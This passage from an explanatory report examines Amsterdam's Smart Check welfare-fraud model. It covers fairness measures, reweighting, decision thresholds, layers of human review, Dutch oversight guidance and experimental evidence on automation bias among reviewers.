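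However, at base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, an equal false positive share makes a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. The difference almost disappears when few applications are worth investigating. At base rates of 8% and 5%, it is only about 3%. The two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model in a test set full of suspicious cases, but they will usually agree in live use.

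The handbook includes a decision tree for choosing a measure, developed for a bias-testing toolkit called Aequitas. Users must say whether they trust the labels before they reach any measure based on errors. If they don't, the tree leads to a different kind of test, which estimates how a person's score would change if they belonged to another group. The city knew its labels were subjective, so it had reason to doubt every error-based measure, including the one it picked.

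Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology who studied the methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, advises caution with such trees. She argues in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) that an organisation must be able to explain why a measure suits its particular algorithm. Some of the 14 data professionals she interviewed first describe the possible harm in plain language and then look for a number that measures it, which seems the better order.

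No measure can settle whether a difference is unlawful. Dutch law allows a neutral-looking rule to affect one group more than another if the aim is legitimate and the means are suitable, proportionate and the least intrusive available. As Weerts points out, a court has to judge from the context whether a rule meets these conditions.

### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

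The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. They made the opposite mistakes, more often wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted, a technique called reweighting. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

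The top line is the share expected if group and label were unrelated. Suppose an office has 500 Western and 500 non-Western training cases, and staff judged 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western cases worth investigating.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
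| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

After weighting, half of each group in the data counts as worth investigating, so the model can no longer learn that one group is riskier. Amsterdam's weights moved the data toward this balance. The city corrected only for nationality, not for characteristics such as gender.

Whether reweighting makes a model fairer depends on why the groups differed. If staff had mislabelled non-Western applicants, reweighting would partly correct their mistake. If the difference was real, reweighting would make the model underestimate the chance of an error in one group and overestimate it in the other, so the same score would mean different chances for the two groups. The training data alone cannot show which is true.

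Ionescu and colleagues measured the harm reweighting can do when the difference between groups is real. They simulated thousands of datasets with accurate labels, with healthcare in mind, where a missed case means a patient goes untreated. Reweighting brought the groups' miss rates closer together. But when a minority had the higher base rate, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, whose miss rate rose by 6 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

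In Amsterdam's first results, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city wrote in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. However, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had also grown substantially, but the city had not compared those two groups.

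Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, for example. Testing every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would average only 50 per group.

### What happened in the pilot

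In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists it as running from April to July and the tool as out of use from September. According to Pulitzer Center, officials had planned to start in March.

The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without. The city had built the model to reduce the number of people it investigated, but it investigated more than before. The model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

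Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Reweighting may have overcorrected, since it lowers scores for the group with the higher recorded base rate and raises them for the other. The fall in base rates between test and pilot is an unlikely cause. If the groups had equal false positive shares in a test set like the one above, and their false positive rates had stayed the same in the pilot, non-Dutch applicants would have received more of the wrong flags, not fewer.

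Bias among the investigators who checked the flags could also explain the pattern. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they would have confirmed more of that group's flags, and its false positive share would have looked low. This explanation would also fit the city's earlier test of its caseworkers. To rule it out, the city could have asked experts to judge the same files again without knowing the applicants' nationality.

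The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of less than 5, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. In both cases the model wrongly flagged women "22% more often" than men, so an office should always report the counts behind such a ratio.

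It is also unclear what the city could compare the model with. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so there were no current figures on caseworkers.

According to the Pulitzer Center, Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, told councillors in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. A companion article, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end of the project to autumn 2024 instead. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy firm Deloitte.

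### What a higher threshold would have changed

A threshold of 0.56 sounds like "more likely than not". With training data in which about half the cases were worth investigating, it meant something else in everyday use. The base rate correction from the section on thresholds gives:

corrected odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

These odds mean that the city was sending people to investigators when there was perhaps a chance of about 9% that their application needed investigation. To select only applications that were more likely than not to need it, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.93.

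The 7% in this calculation is the share that caseworkers flagged. The share worth investigating could be lower, because more than half of the investigations found nothing, or higher, because caseworkers missed some cases.

| Assumed true rate | What a score of 0.56 means |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4% |
| 7% | 9% |
| 15% | 18% |

Even these figures are rough, because the correction assumes that the training cases without the label resembled ordinary sound applications, although someone had found each of them suspicious enough to investigate. The city could have estimated the true rate by investigating a random sample of applications before the pilot.

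Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations and fewer people wrongly flagged, but the model would also have missed more people it should have flagged. The change might also have made the model compare better with caseworkers. The pilot compared a long list from the model with the shorter list that caseworkers would have made, and a fair comparison needs lists of equal length.

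A higher threshold would not have corrected the labels or changed the model's ranking of people, and it would not reliably have removed the gap between groups. If it had halved the wrong flags for both men and women, fewer people would have been harmed, but women would still have been 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The gap could also have widened, because it depends on who has the highest scores.

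A separate threshold for each group could have closed the gap. But the city would then have used gender or nationality to decide which of two people with the same score to investigate. Dutch equal treatment law forbids using such characteristics as an explicit factor, with few exceptions.

### Two readings of the failure

De Zwart thinks the city did everything the responsible-AI guidance recommends for something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more generally that agencies have no reliable record of who commits fraud, so they train models on past suspicion, which falls mostly on marginalised people. Removing ethnicity or postcode does not help, because housing and spending patterns carry the same information. Amnesty International concludes that models predicting welfare fraud will inevitably discriminate, and that doing better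 than random selection is not enough to justify them.

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a decision, because it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

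Smart Check supports Amnesty International's criticism of the labels, since the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. It gives less support to the word "inevitably". A model that simply reproduced old suspicion of migrants should have kept flagging them, but the direction of the bias changed between the test and the pilot. Still, one model trained on 3,400 cases, with a badly placed threshold, cannot show what every such model would do. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have independently evaluated comparatively few systems in live use, so there are few other cases to learn from.

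Validation largely worked, since the city tested the model, found that it failed and stopped. Many agencies have done far less. But a calculation on paper would have revealed the threshold problem before any real applicant was involved. And after measuring the bias of both its caseworkers and its model, the city removed the model but left the caseworkers' process as it was.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. No test could have proved this, because every sample leaves some uncertainty and the measures conflict. Before a pilot, an office needs to decide which measure matters most, how large a gap it will accept, and whether its current process would pass the same test.

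### Testing for bias without data on ethnicity or disability

Amsterdam could compare errors across nationalities because it had people's nationality on file. Most offices know people's age and gender, but few know their ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. European data protection law treats these three as sensitive data and forbids using them unless an exception applies. Leaving them out of the model prevents an office from using them directly, but also from seeing whether other facts serve as proxies for them.

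Weerts describes the exceptions open to a Dutch office. It can ask people for explicit consent, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone who depends on the office for money may not feel free to say no. It can rely on a substantial public interest only if a national law provides for that, and the Netherlands had no general law of this kind when Weerts wrote in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has an exception for detecting discrimination, but only under strict conditions and for systems the Act covers. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, so an office should check the current text.

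For many public bodies, the most promising way to test for differences between groups is through the national statistics office. Statistics Netherlands may use sensitive data for research under its own law. An agency can send it a list of who was flagged, and the statisticians can link the list to data on migration background and return totals for each group. The agency never learns any individual's background. In one Dutch case that Weerts cites, a test with data on origin showed that officials who selected students by hand for home visits to check their grants picked those with a non-European migration background six times as often as other students.

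An office can also search for unequal treatment without sensitive data. An "unsupervised" tool groups similar cases into clusters and looks for those in which the model makes unusually many mistakes. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applies one to a Dutch government model. People who know the caseload must then work out who is in a suspicious cluster, for example students living close to their parents, and whether a protected group is overrepresented there. A clean result is weak evidence of fairness, since members of a protected group may be scattered over many clusters.

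The US tax researchers estimated race from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a lower and an upper limit for the gap. This works only where names indicate race well enough, and in Europe an estimate of someone's ethnicity probably counts as sensitive data. It does not work for disability, which a name does not reveal. A benefit agency may know who receives a disability payment, but its records omit disabled people who never claimed one or whose claim it refused.

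Even with complete data on groups, an office may lack data on outcomes. An office that investigates only the people it flags would also have to investigate a random sample to estimate false positive rates or miss rates for any group. Weerts's interviewees found these samples hard to defend at work, because inspectors see little point in checking cases that are almost certainly in order.

Comparing groups also takes large samples. If the actual false positive share is 8% in one group and 10% in another, an office needs about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A city with a few hundred applicants of a particular nationality will not reach that number in one pilot. It can pool several years of data if the model and the way staff judge cases have not changed. It can also combine nationalities into broader groups, but this may hide a problem that affects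 only one of them.

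## Arranging the layers of human review

Amsterdam's model only flagged applications for investigators and did not reject anyone by itself. The hypothetical office with the stricter threshold works the same way. It flags 2,070 of its 100,000 claims, 600 of them rightly and 1,470 wrongly. The number of people refused despite having correct claims depends on who reviews the flags, what they see and whether anyone checks their work.

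### What each layer can catch

An office can arrange its review in layers, each of them a point at which someone can stop or correct a decision.

| Layer | Errors it is well placed to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| First check of the flag | Typing mistakes, outdated records, an explanation already on file | Anything missing from the file |
| Fuller investigation | Misunderstandings that the claimant, a landlord or an employer can clear up | The investigator's own misreading of the facts |
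| Separate decision-maker | Thin evidence, misapplied law | Evidence the investigator left out |
| Supervisor or second reader | One colleague's slips and biases | Mistakes that both readers make |
| Oversight of patterns | Differences between groups, reviewers or months | A single mistake, while there is still time to prevent harm |
| Reasons and appeal | Errors that only the person concerned would notice | Errors affecting people who never appeal |

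The first check is quick, and the claimant may never know about it. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) issued in March 2025, gives two examples of what this check can resolve: an amount that looks suspiciously high because of a misplaced comma, and an address field that is empty because the person has a protected address. A fuller investigation can bring in facts from outside the file, but the draft warns that further inquiries can themselves affect people significantly. An office should therefore open a fuller investigation only if the first check leaves a specific question unanswered.

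An investigator who has pursued a suspicion for three weeks may want to see it confirmed, which is the case for having someone else decide the claim. A colleague who took no part in the investigation can ask whether the evidence would justify refusing the claim if no model had flagged it.

Putting several steps between a flag and a decision does not make the decision independent of the flag. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at eleven Dutch public agencies. In the typical sequence they describe, the system suggests a case, an inspector reads the records and visits the home, and a fine follows if the inspector finds a violation. The tool determined whose home the inspector visited, and the inspector may have arrived expecting to find something, although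 agencies generally felt that the tool did not determine the outcome. The researchers call their findings indicative because they did not check how the agencies worked in practice and only 36 of the 86 organisations they surveyed completed the questionnaire.

Layers of review that start from a flag cannot find the 1,400 wrong claims that the invented model missed, so the office needs its control sample for those.

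### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

A reviewer who keeps clearing flags caused by an outdated address register can correct each case but cannot repair the register. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, divide oversight by what the overseer is able to change:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The overseer can stop, change or override one before it does harm.
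- Systemic oversight usually works with combined data from days or weeks. The overseer can retrain or redesign the model, or change the staffing and procedures around it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer can, for example, order the developers to retrain a model after complaints.

In a benefits office, everyone from the first reviewer to the second reader does real-time oversight. The analysts who monitor error rates do systemic oversight, and an internal auditor or data protection officer can oversee compliance. An appeal doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the person affected has to start it.

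Systemic oversight can reveal problems that are not visible in any single file. Suppose the office randomly assigns 200 flags to each of two reviewers, and one clears 68% while the other clears 40%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points, so a claimant's outcome depends on which reviewer gets the file.

Gaube and colleagues recommend that an office ask, for each layer, whether overseers get the right information, notice what matters in it, interpret it correctly, and have the power and a practical way to act on it. They also want the layers connected, so that the reviewer with the outdated register can report it to somebody who can fix it. When they tried their template on a hiring process, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The trials tested whether the template was usable, and it is still unknown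 whether organisations that fill it in make fewer mistakes.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the reviewer in the invented office refuses 85% of the flagged claims that are wrong and clears 90% of those that are correct. The reviewer then refuses 510 of the 600 wrong claims and 147 of the 1,470 correct ones, so more than a fifth of all refusals go to people with correct claims. A reviewer who cleared only half of the correct claims would refuse 735 of them, more than the 510 wrong claims refused.

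The office could send all 657 proposed refusals to a second reviewer of equal skill and refuse a claim only if both agree. If the second reviewer judges independently, this would leave about 15 of the 147 wrongful refusals (10%) but only about 434 of the 510 correct ones (85%).

With the costs used earlier, the 657 extra reviews cost about €26,000, and the 76 wrong claims that now get through cost about €46,000. In return, the office avoids 132 wrongful refusals. The second review is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about €550 of harm, and someone wrongly refused a €600 payment loses more than that even without counting any rent arrears that follow.

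An office with more staff could have two people judge every flag independently and ask a third to settle disagreements. If all three are equally skilled, this arrangement upholds fewer wrong flags and dismisses fewer correct ones than a single reviewer would, but it takes more than twice the work.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Correct refusals | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2,070 | 510 | 147 |
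| Second reviewer checks refusals | 2,727 | 434 | 15 |
| Two reviewers on every flag, a third settles disagreements | 4,558 | 564 | 41 |

These figures depend on independence, which is easy to lose. The first reviewer's notes set out the evidence for refusal and omit whatever the first reviewer overlooked. A second reader who starts from those notes will sometimes just accept the conclusion. If *d* is the share of proposed refusals in which that happens, then:

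wrongful refusals left = 147 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.10)

correct refusals left = 510 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.85)

| Share in which the second reader just follows the first | Wrongful refusals left | Correct refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 434 |
| 25% | 48 | 453 |
| 50% | 81 | 472 |
| 75% | 114 | 491 |
| 100% | 147 | 510 |

If the second reader follows the first half the time, half of the benefit is gone, but the office still pays for 657 reviews.

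*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people review a decision. In the sequential form, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. The EDPS considers this suitable for administrative decisions that allow time for reflection. In the parallel form, each person decides without knowing the other's verdict, so neither can influence the other. An office can get much of the benefit of both by passing on the file after the first review but withholding the notes and verdict until the second reviewer has recorded a decision.

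Withholding the first reviewer's notes from the second does not help when a misleading file causes both to make the same mistake. Suppose 294 of the 1,470 correct claims are hard to judge, and each reviewer wrongly refuses 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest. One reviewer still makes 147 wrongful refusals, but two who never communicate would both refuse about 48 of the correct claims, rather than the 15 expected if all claims were equally hard to judge. For the hard files, a phone call to the claimant would probably help more than another reviewer.

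Reviewers may also take less care when they know that someone else will check. If two reviewers each cleared only 70% of the wrong flags they saw, about 132 wrongful refusals would remain, only slightly fewer than with one careful reviewer.

Rereading only a sample of refusals takes less time and helps estimate how often reviewers go wrong, but it leaves most of the people wrongly refused without help. A supervisor who rereads one in ten would catch about 13 of the 147 wrongful refusals. The EDPS adds that offices often sample decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened.

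### The Dutch guidance of July 2025

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), groups the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance.

The March draft contains detailed questions under the same four headings. The questions under people ask whether reviewers can take account of circumstances that the algorithm ignores. Technology and design covers what appears on the screen and in what order. Process covers workload and the freedom to disagree, and governance covers written policy, training and monitoring. The draft says it is not a checklist, since not every question applies to every process.

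PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations commenting on the draft guidance asked what legal status the final document would have. Within weeks, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cited the guidance in its August 2025 letter to the Tax Administration. The letter warned that time pressure or an unclear system can weaken an official's contribution so much that the decision may legally count as solely automated.

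### Should reviewers see the score?

The first argument for hiding the score is anchoring, people's tendency to hold on to whatever they see first. The Dutch draft warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" will influence the reviewer's judgement, and that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none.

Hiding the score from reviewers also makes their decisions a better test of the model. Reviewers who know the score are partly influenced by it, so an office that measures the model against their decisions will overestimate its accuracy.

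One agency in the study by Drouen and colleagues hides both the score and whether a client was added to the list at random, so that advisers meet everyone without prejudice. The UK benefits department does something similar with Universal Credit advances. The Dutch agency uses its tool to offer people extra support, so a wrong flag there probably does less damage than one in a fraud check.

The case for openness is based on a rule from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) that officials must understand how the selection works. In its 2024 advice, the authority adds that the office must be able to account for how the selection works, so that the person selected can defend themselves in court.

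Telling reviewers why the model flagged a claim also has practical advantages. Suppose the model flags a claim because three other claimants use the same bank account. A reviewer who sees only this claimant's file might find nothing wrong and approve a fraudulent claim. If the account belongs to a shelter that receives money for its residents, a reviewer who knows the reason for the flag can clear all four claims and report the problem to the people who maintain the model.

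Some agencies know they fall short of the authority's standard. One told Drouen and colleagues that its staff get no explanation of what the system did and that this does not quite meet the authority's interpretation.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are largely about different information. A number or a "high risk" label threatens independent judgement most, and it tells the reviewer little about how the selection works. To assess the selection, the reviewer needs to know the reason for it. In its August letter the authority asked that officials understand at least in outline how a tool arrives at its selection, which doesn't obviously require a score on the screen. An office can combine the two aims in several ways:

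- **Judge first, then look.** The reviewer records a provisional decision, sees the reason for the flag and then confirms or changes the decision. The office keeps both versions and can measure how often the flag changed people's minds.
- **Show the reason without the score.** The screen says that the rent on the form differs from the rent in the register, and the reviewer finds out which is right.
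- **Divide the work between two people.** One decides the claim without seeing the flag. The other, who knows the model, checks whether the reason for the selection holds. The Dutch draft describes a similar "team-in-the-loop" for cases in which nobody can master both the subject and the algorithm.
- **Teach the model's record.** Every reviewer learns that about 71% of the flags are wrong, but nobody sees the score of an individual claim.

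When a decision can wait, the best default seems to be for reviewers to judge the case before seeing the reason for the flag. This is slower, and a reviewer may defend a first opinion out of pride. The EDPS likewise suggests recording a prior decision for tasks that are not urgent. In the invented office, reviewers would also need to know the 71% figure, because someone who assumes that most flags are right will read an ambiguous file as supporting the flag.

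Adding a small number of random claims does little to disguise the flagged ones. If the office adds 230 random claims to its 2,070 flags, nine in ten cases in the queue are still flagged, and reviewers can guess that any given case probably was. An even mix would take 2,070 random claims and cost about €83,000. But a small number is still useful for measurement and reminds reviewers what ordinary claims look like. An agency told Drouen and colleagues that staff who see only offenders start to believe that people in general tend to break the rules.

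### What an explanation should contain

A useful explanation gives the reviewer something to check, such as "The form gives a rent of €950, and the register gave €590 two years ago". The reviewer can also see from this that the rent may simply have changed since then. "Housing costs raised the score by 0.14" gives the reviewer nothing to check. The Dutch draft similarly says that a risk score of 0.5 alone means little to somebody who does not know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. It suggests naming specific risks instead of giving one general score.

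The EDPS cautions that explanations usually describe how a system works in routine cases and may not show that it cannot handle an unusual one. A simple, plausible explanation can also make people trust a wrong output more. An office can counter this by listing information the model lacks, such as whether someone is ill or has recently separated. The reviewer should also be able to correct the data, because an official who can only click "agree" or "disagree" cannot record that the rent in the register is out of date.

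Some respondents to the Dutch consultation described certain algorithms as virtually impossible for reviewers to follow, according to PPC Land. Better screens will not make such algorithms understandable. The EDPS notes that many scholars prefer models that people can understand directly for decisions with serious consequences. An office has to decide whether to use such a model before it starts building the system.

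### Minutes per case

The Dutch draft sets no minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision. It recommends timing reviewers before the system goes live, and it criticizes daily quotas.

The review budget determines the time per case, even if nobody sets that time deliberately. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the 2,070 flags need 1,035 hours. An office with only 345 hours has 10 minutes per flag, in which a reviewer can compare two records but is unlikely to reach a landlord. It would be better to raise the threshold and review a third of the flags carefully, provided the office says openly that it will miss more wrong claims.

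Average review time also doesn't show whether reviewers spend longer on the harder files. Many flags take two minutes to clear, and reviewers should spend the time saved on files that are hard to judge, but a fixed quota discourages this.

### Authority to disagree, and who has to explain

Reviewers may have the formal power to override a flag but, as the EDPS notes, fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. The Dutch draft cites Poland's employment service, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change and a trainer warned some of them that the ministry would ask for explanations. Staff rarely departed from the algorithm's result.

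Reviewers who fear blame are likely to refuse claims when in doubt, even if managers never ask them to. If the office discovers one of the 90 wrong claims that the reviewer let through, it can trace the approval to the reviewer, but it will never learn of most of the 147 wrongful refusals.

The draft recommends that offices check the quality of reviewers' work but not punish them for mistakes when they override an algorithm. It also acknowledges that monitoring can make reviewers reluctant to question the system. To reduce that effect, an office can record agreement and disagreement with the algorithm in the same way, and respond to honest mistakes of either kind with coaching.

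Requiring a written justification only for overrides makes it easier for reviewers to agree with a flag than to clear it. In the hypothetical office, the careful reviewer clears 1,413 flags, of which 1,323 were wrong and 90 were right. A reviewer who clears only half of the wrong flags clears 825 in total. If each override requires a five-minute note, the careful reviewer spends about 118 hours writing notes, about 49 hours more than the other reviewer.

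The EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain why they rejected an output. Under the Dutch draft, training should prepare reviewers to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting one, which is the safer rule. A one-sentence justification is enough in most cases if it names a fact about the claim, not just the model's high-risk rating.

### Training and testing reviewers

Training should show reviewers how the model fails. The EDPS recommends including real examples of wrong outputs, citing research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. The Dutch draft adds that reviewers should know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, which groups it may flag more often and how the result changes when a fact changes. It also says training should make clear that reviewers may reject a result without being penalised.

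Most of the agencies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed offer online courses, though one interviewee found the government-wide courses too theoretical for people who handle cases. Two agencies made larger changes. One began hiring more educated decision staff to strengthen critical thinking. The other stopped requiring reviewers to follow a fixed series of steps and let them decide what to do next, since reviewers without that discretion can make little use of their training.

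Offices also need to test whether reviewers catch errors. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final Dutch guidance includes override rates among the things to monitor. A good override rate depends on the model's precision. In the invented office, only 29% of the flags are right, so the careful reviewer overrides 68% of them. If reviewers followed the model in 95% of cases, they would refuse at least 1,366 correct claims.

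Even the right override rate is weak evidence of careful review. A person who cleared 68% of the flags at random would have the same override rate as the careful reviewer, but would make about 190 correct refusals and 467 wrongful ones. To tell the two apart, the office needs cases with known answers. The Dutch draft suggests occasionally planting misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice, much as airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of luggage. With 100 planted claims known to be correct, an office can easily distinguish a reviewer who clears about 90% from one who clears about half. The planted claims must be fictitious or already settled, so that no real person waits for the result.

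In *Bias in the Loop*, written for American fraud investigators, Ugale (2026) argues that working under pressure predictably leads people to rely too heavily on risk scores. Ugale therefore recommends that agencies use pilots and audits to examine how people use a tool, as well as how accurate the model is.

### Reasons and appeal

Claimants know things that reviewers cannot find in the file, such as that their rent went up in March. They can supply this information on appeal, but only if the refusal letter explains what the office relied on. A letter stating only that the claimant "does not meet the conditions" doesn't tell them what to correct.

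The Dutch authority's 2024 advice also requires the final decision to state that the office used automated risk selection in preparing it. Drouen and colleagues found that the agencies' decisions do not mention it, possibly because the agencies think selection does not influence the assessment. But a person who does not know about the flag cannot argue that it biased the investigation. The authority has since drafted separate guidelines on explaining automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, they distinguish a general explanation of the process from a specific one, and explanations are meant to let people check their data and challenge the result.

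Even a fair appeal process helps only the people who use it. If one in five of the 147 wrongly refused claimants appeals and four in five of those succeed, appeals correct about 24 refusals and leave 123 in place. Those who do not appeal may be ill, afraid of the office or unaware that it made a mistake, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence of good decisions. The 1,323 people whom the reviewer rightly cleared have no refusal to appeal against, even if the check delayed their payment by weeks, so they need a way to complain about the delay.

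An office can catch some errors earlier by sending claimants its reasons before a refusal takes effect and giving them time to reply. If a claimant appeals, someone who took no part in the original decision should examine the claim, so that the first judgment does not influence the second. For the same reason, a second reader should not start from the first reader's notes.

Complaints and successful appeals should also reach the people who run the model. Ten successful appeals about the same outdated register point to a fault that staff deciding individual cases could not have fixed. The office should then correct the label of each claim it wrongly refused, so that the next version of the model does not learn from those errors.

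## What reviewers do with scores: the evidence

Review can stop a wrong flag only if the reviewer notices the error. Researchers have tested whether reviewers do, and their results seem to conflict. Staff in Polish job centres almost never departed from the computer's result, while child protection workers in a Colorado county almost never changed their minds because of a score. Some researchers ran experiments with laypeople or professionals, while others followed officials making real decisions about families or job seekers.

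### Three ways to misuse a score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem that the system did not flag, and an error of commission by acting on a flag despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do.

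Psychologists first documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, trace it to a belief that machines are superior and a reluctance to make mental effort. They also describe selective adherence, in which an official might accept a high-risk score for someone from a stereotyped minority but question the same score for somebody else. The score then makes the prejudice look mathematically supported, and the official may feel less responsible for the decision.

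A reviewer who agrees with a score may be right, so to detect automation bias, a researcher needs cases in which the reviewer had good reason to disagree.

### Experiments with advice that people should question

In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, to test whether people follow algorithms more often than experts. The second and third experiments also tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it fits a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person being assessed.

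| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when the advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No | Yes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The experiments on automation bias compared advice from a person with advice from a computer, so they would not detect people who trust both too much. That comparison suits an office that is replacing a colleague's tip with a computer's flag. To learn whether its reviewers think for themselves, an office needs a group that receives no advice.

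Selective adherence appeared among citizens but not among civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. In that scandal, Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to help select childcare benefit claims for scrutiny. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from others. Civil servants may differ from citizens in training, or they may have answered more carefully because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal was the cause, the effect could fade as people forget it.

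There is some evidence of selective adherence outside experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges, however, have more independence than benefits reviewers.

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human overseers stop discriminatory AI recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Many of the participants made similar choices in their jobs, though none were government officials.

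The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed arithmetic and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained "generic" models and "fair" models to predict who would do well, and let only the generic ones use gender and nationality. Acting as an employer or a lender, each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the people they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a fair one and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

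The warning did not make people follow the generic AI less than the fair one. Professionals slightly favoured women when working alone, but discriminated against them when using the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but a bias based on nationality remained.

Yet the professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

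A weak influence can still produce discrimination if it always favours the same group. If reviewers made 1,000 choices between equally good male and female candidates, they might pick 550 men and 450 women, and nobody reading a single decision would notice anything wrong. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias.

The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, and participants could not ask applicants questions or look anything up. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, interviewees said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

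### Do officials notice a wrong score?

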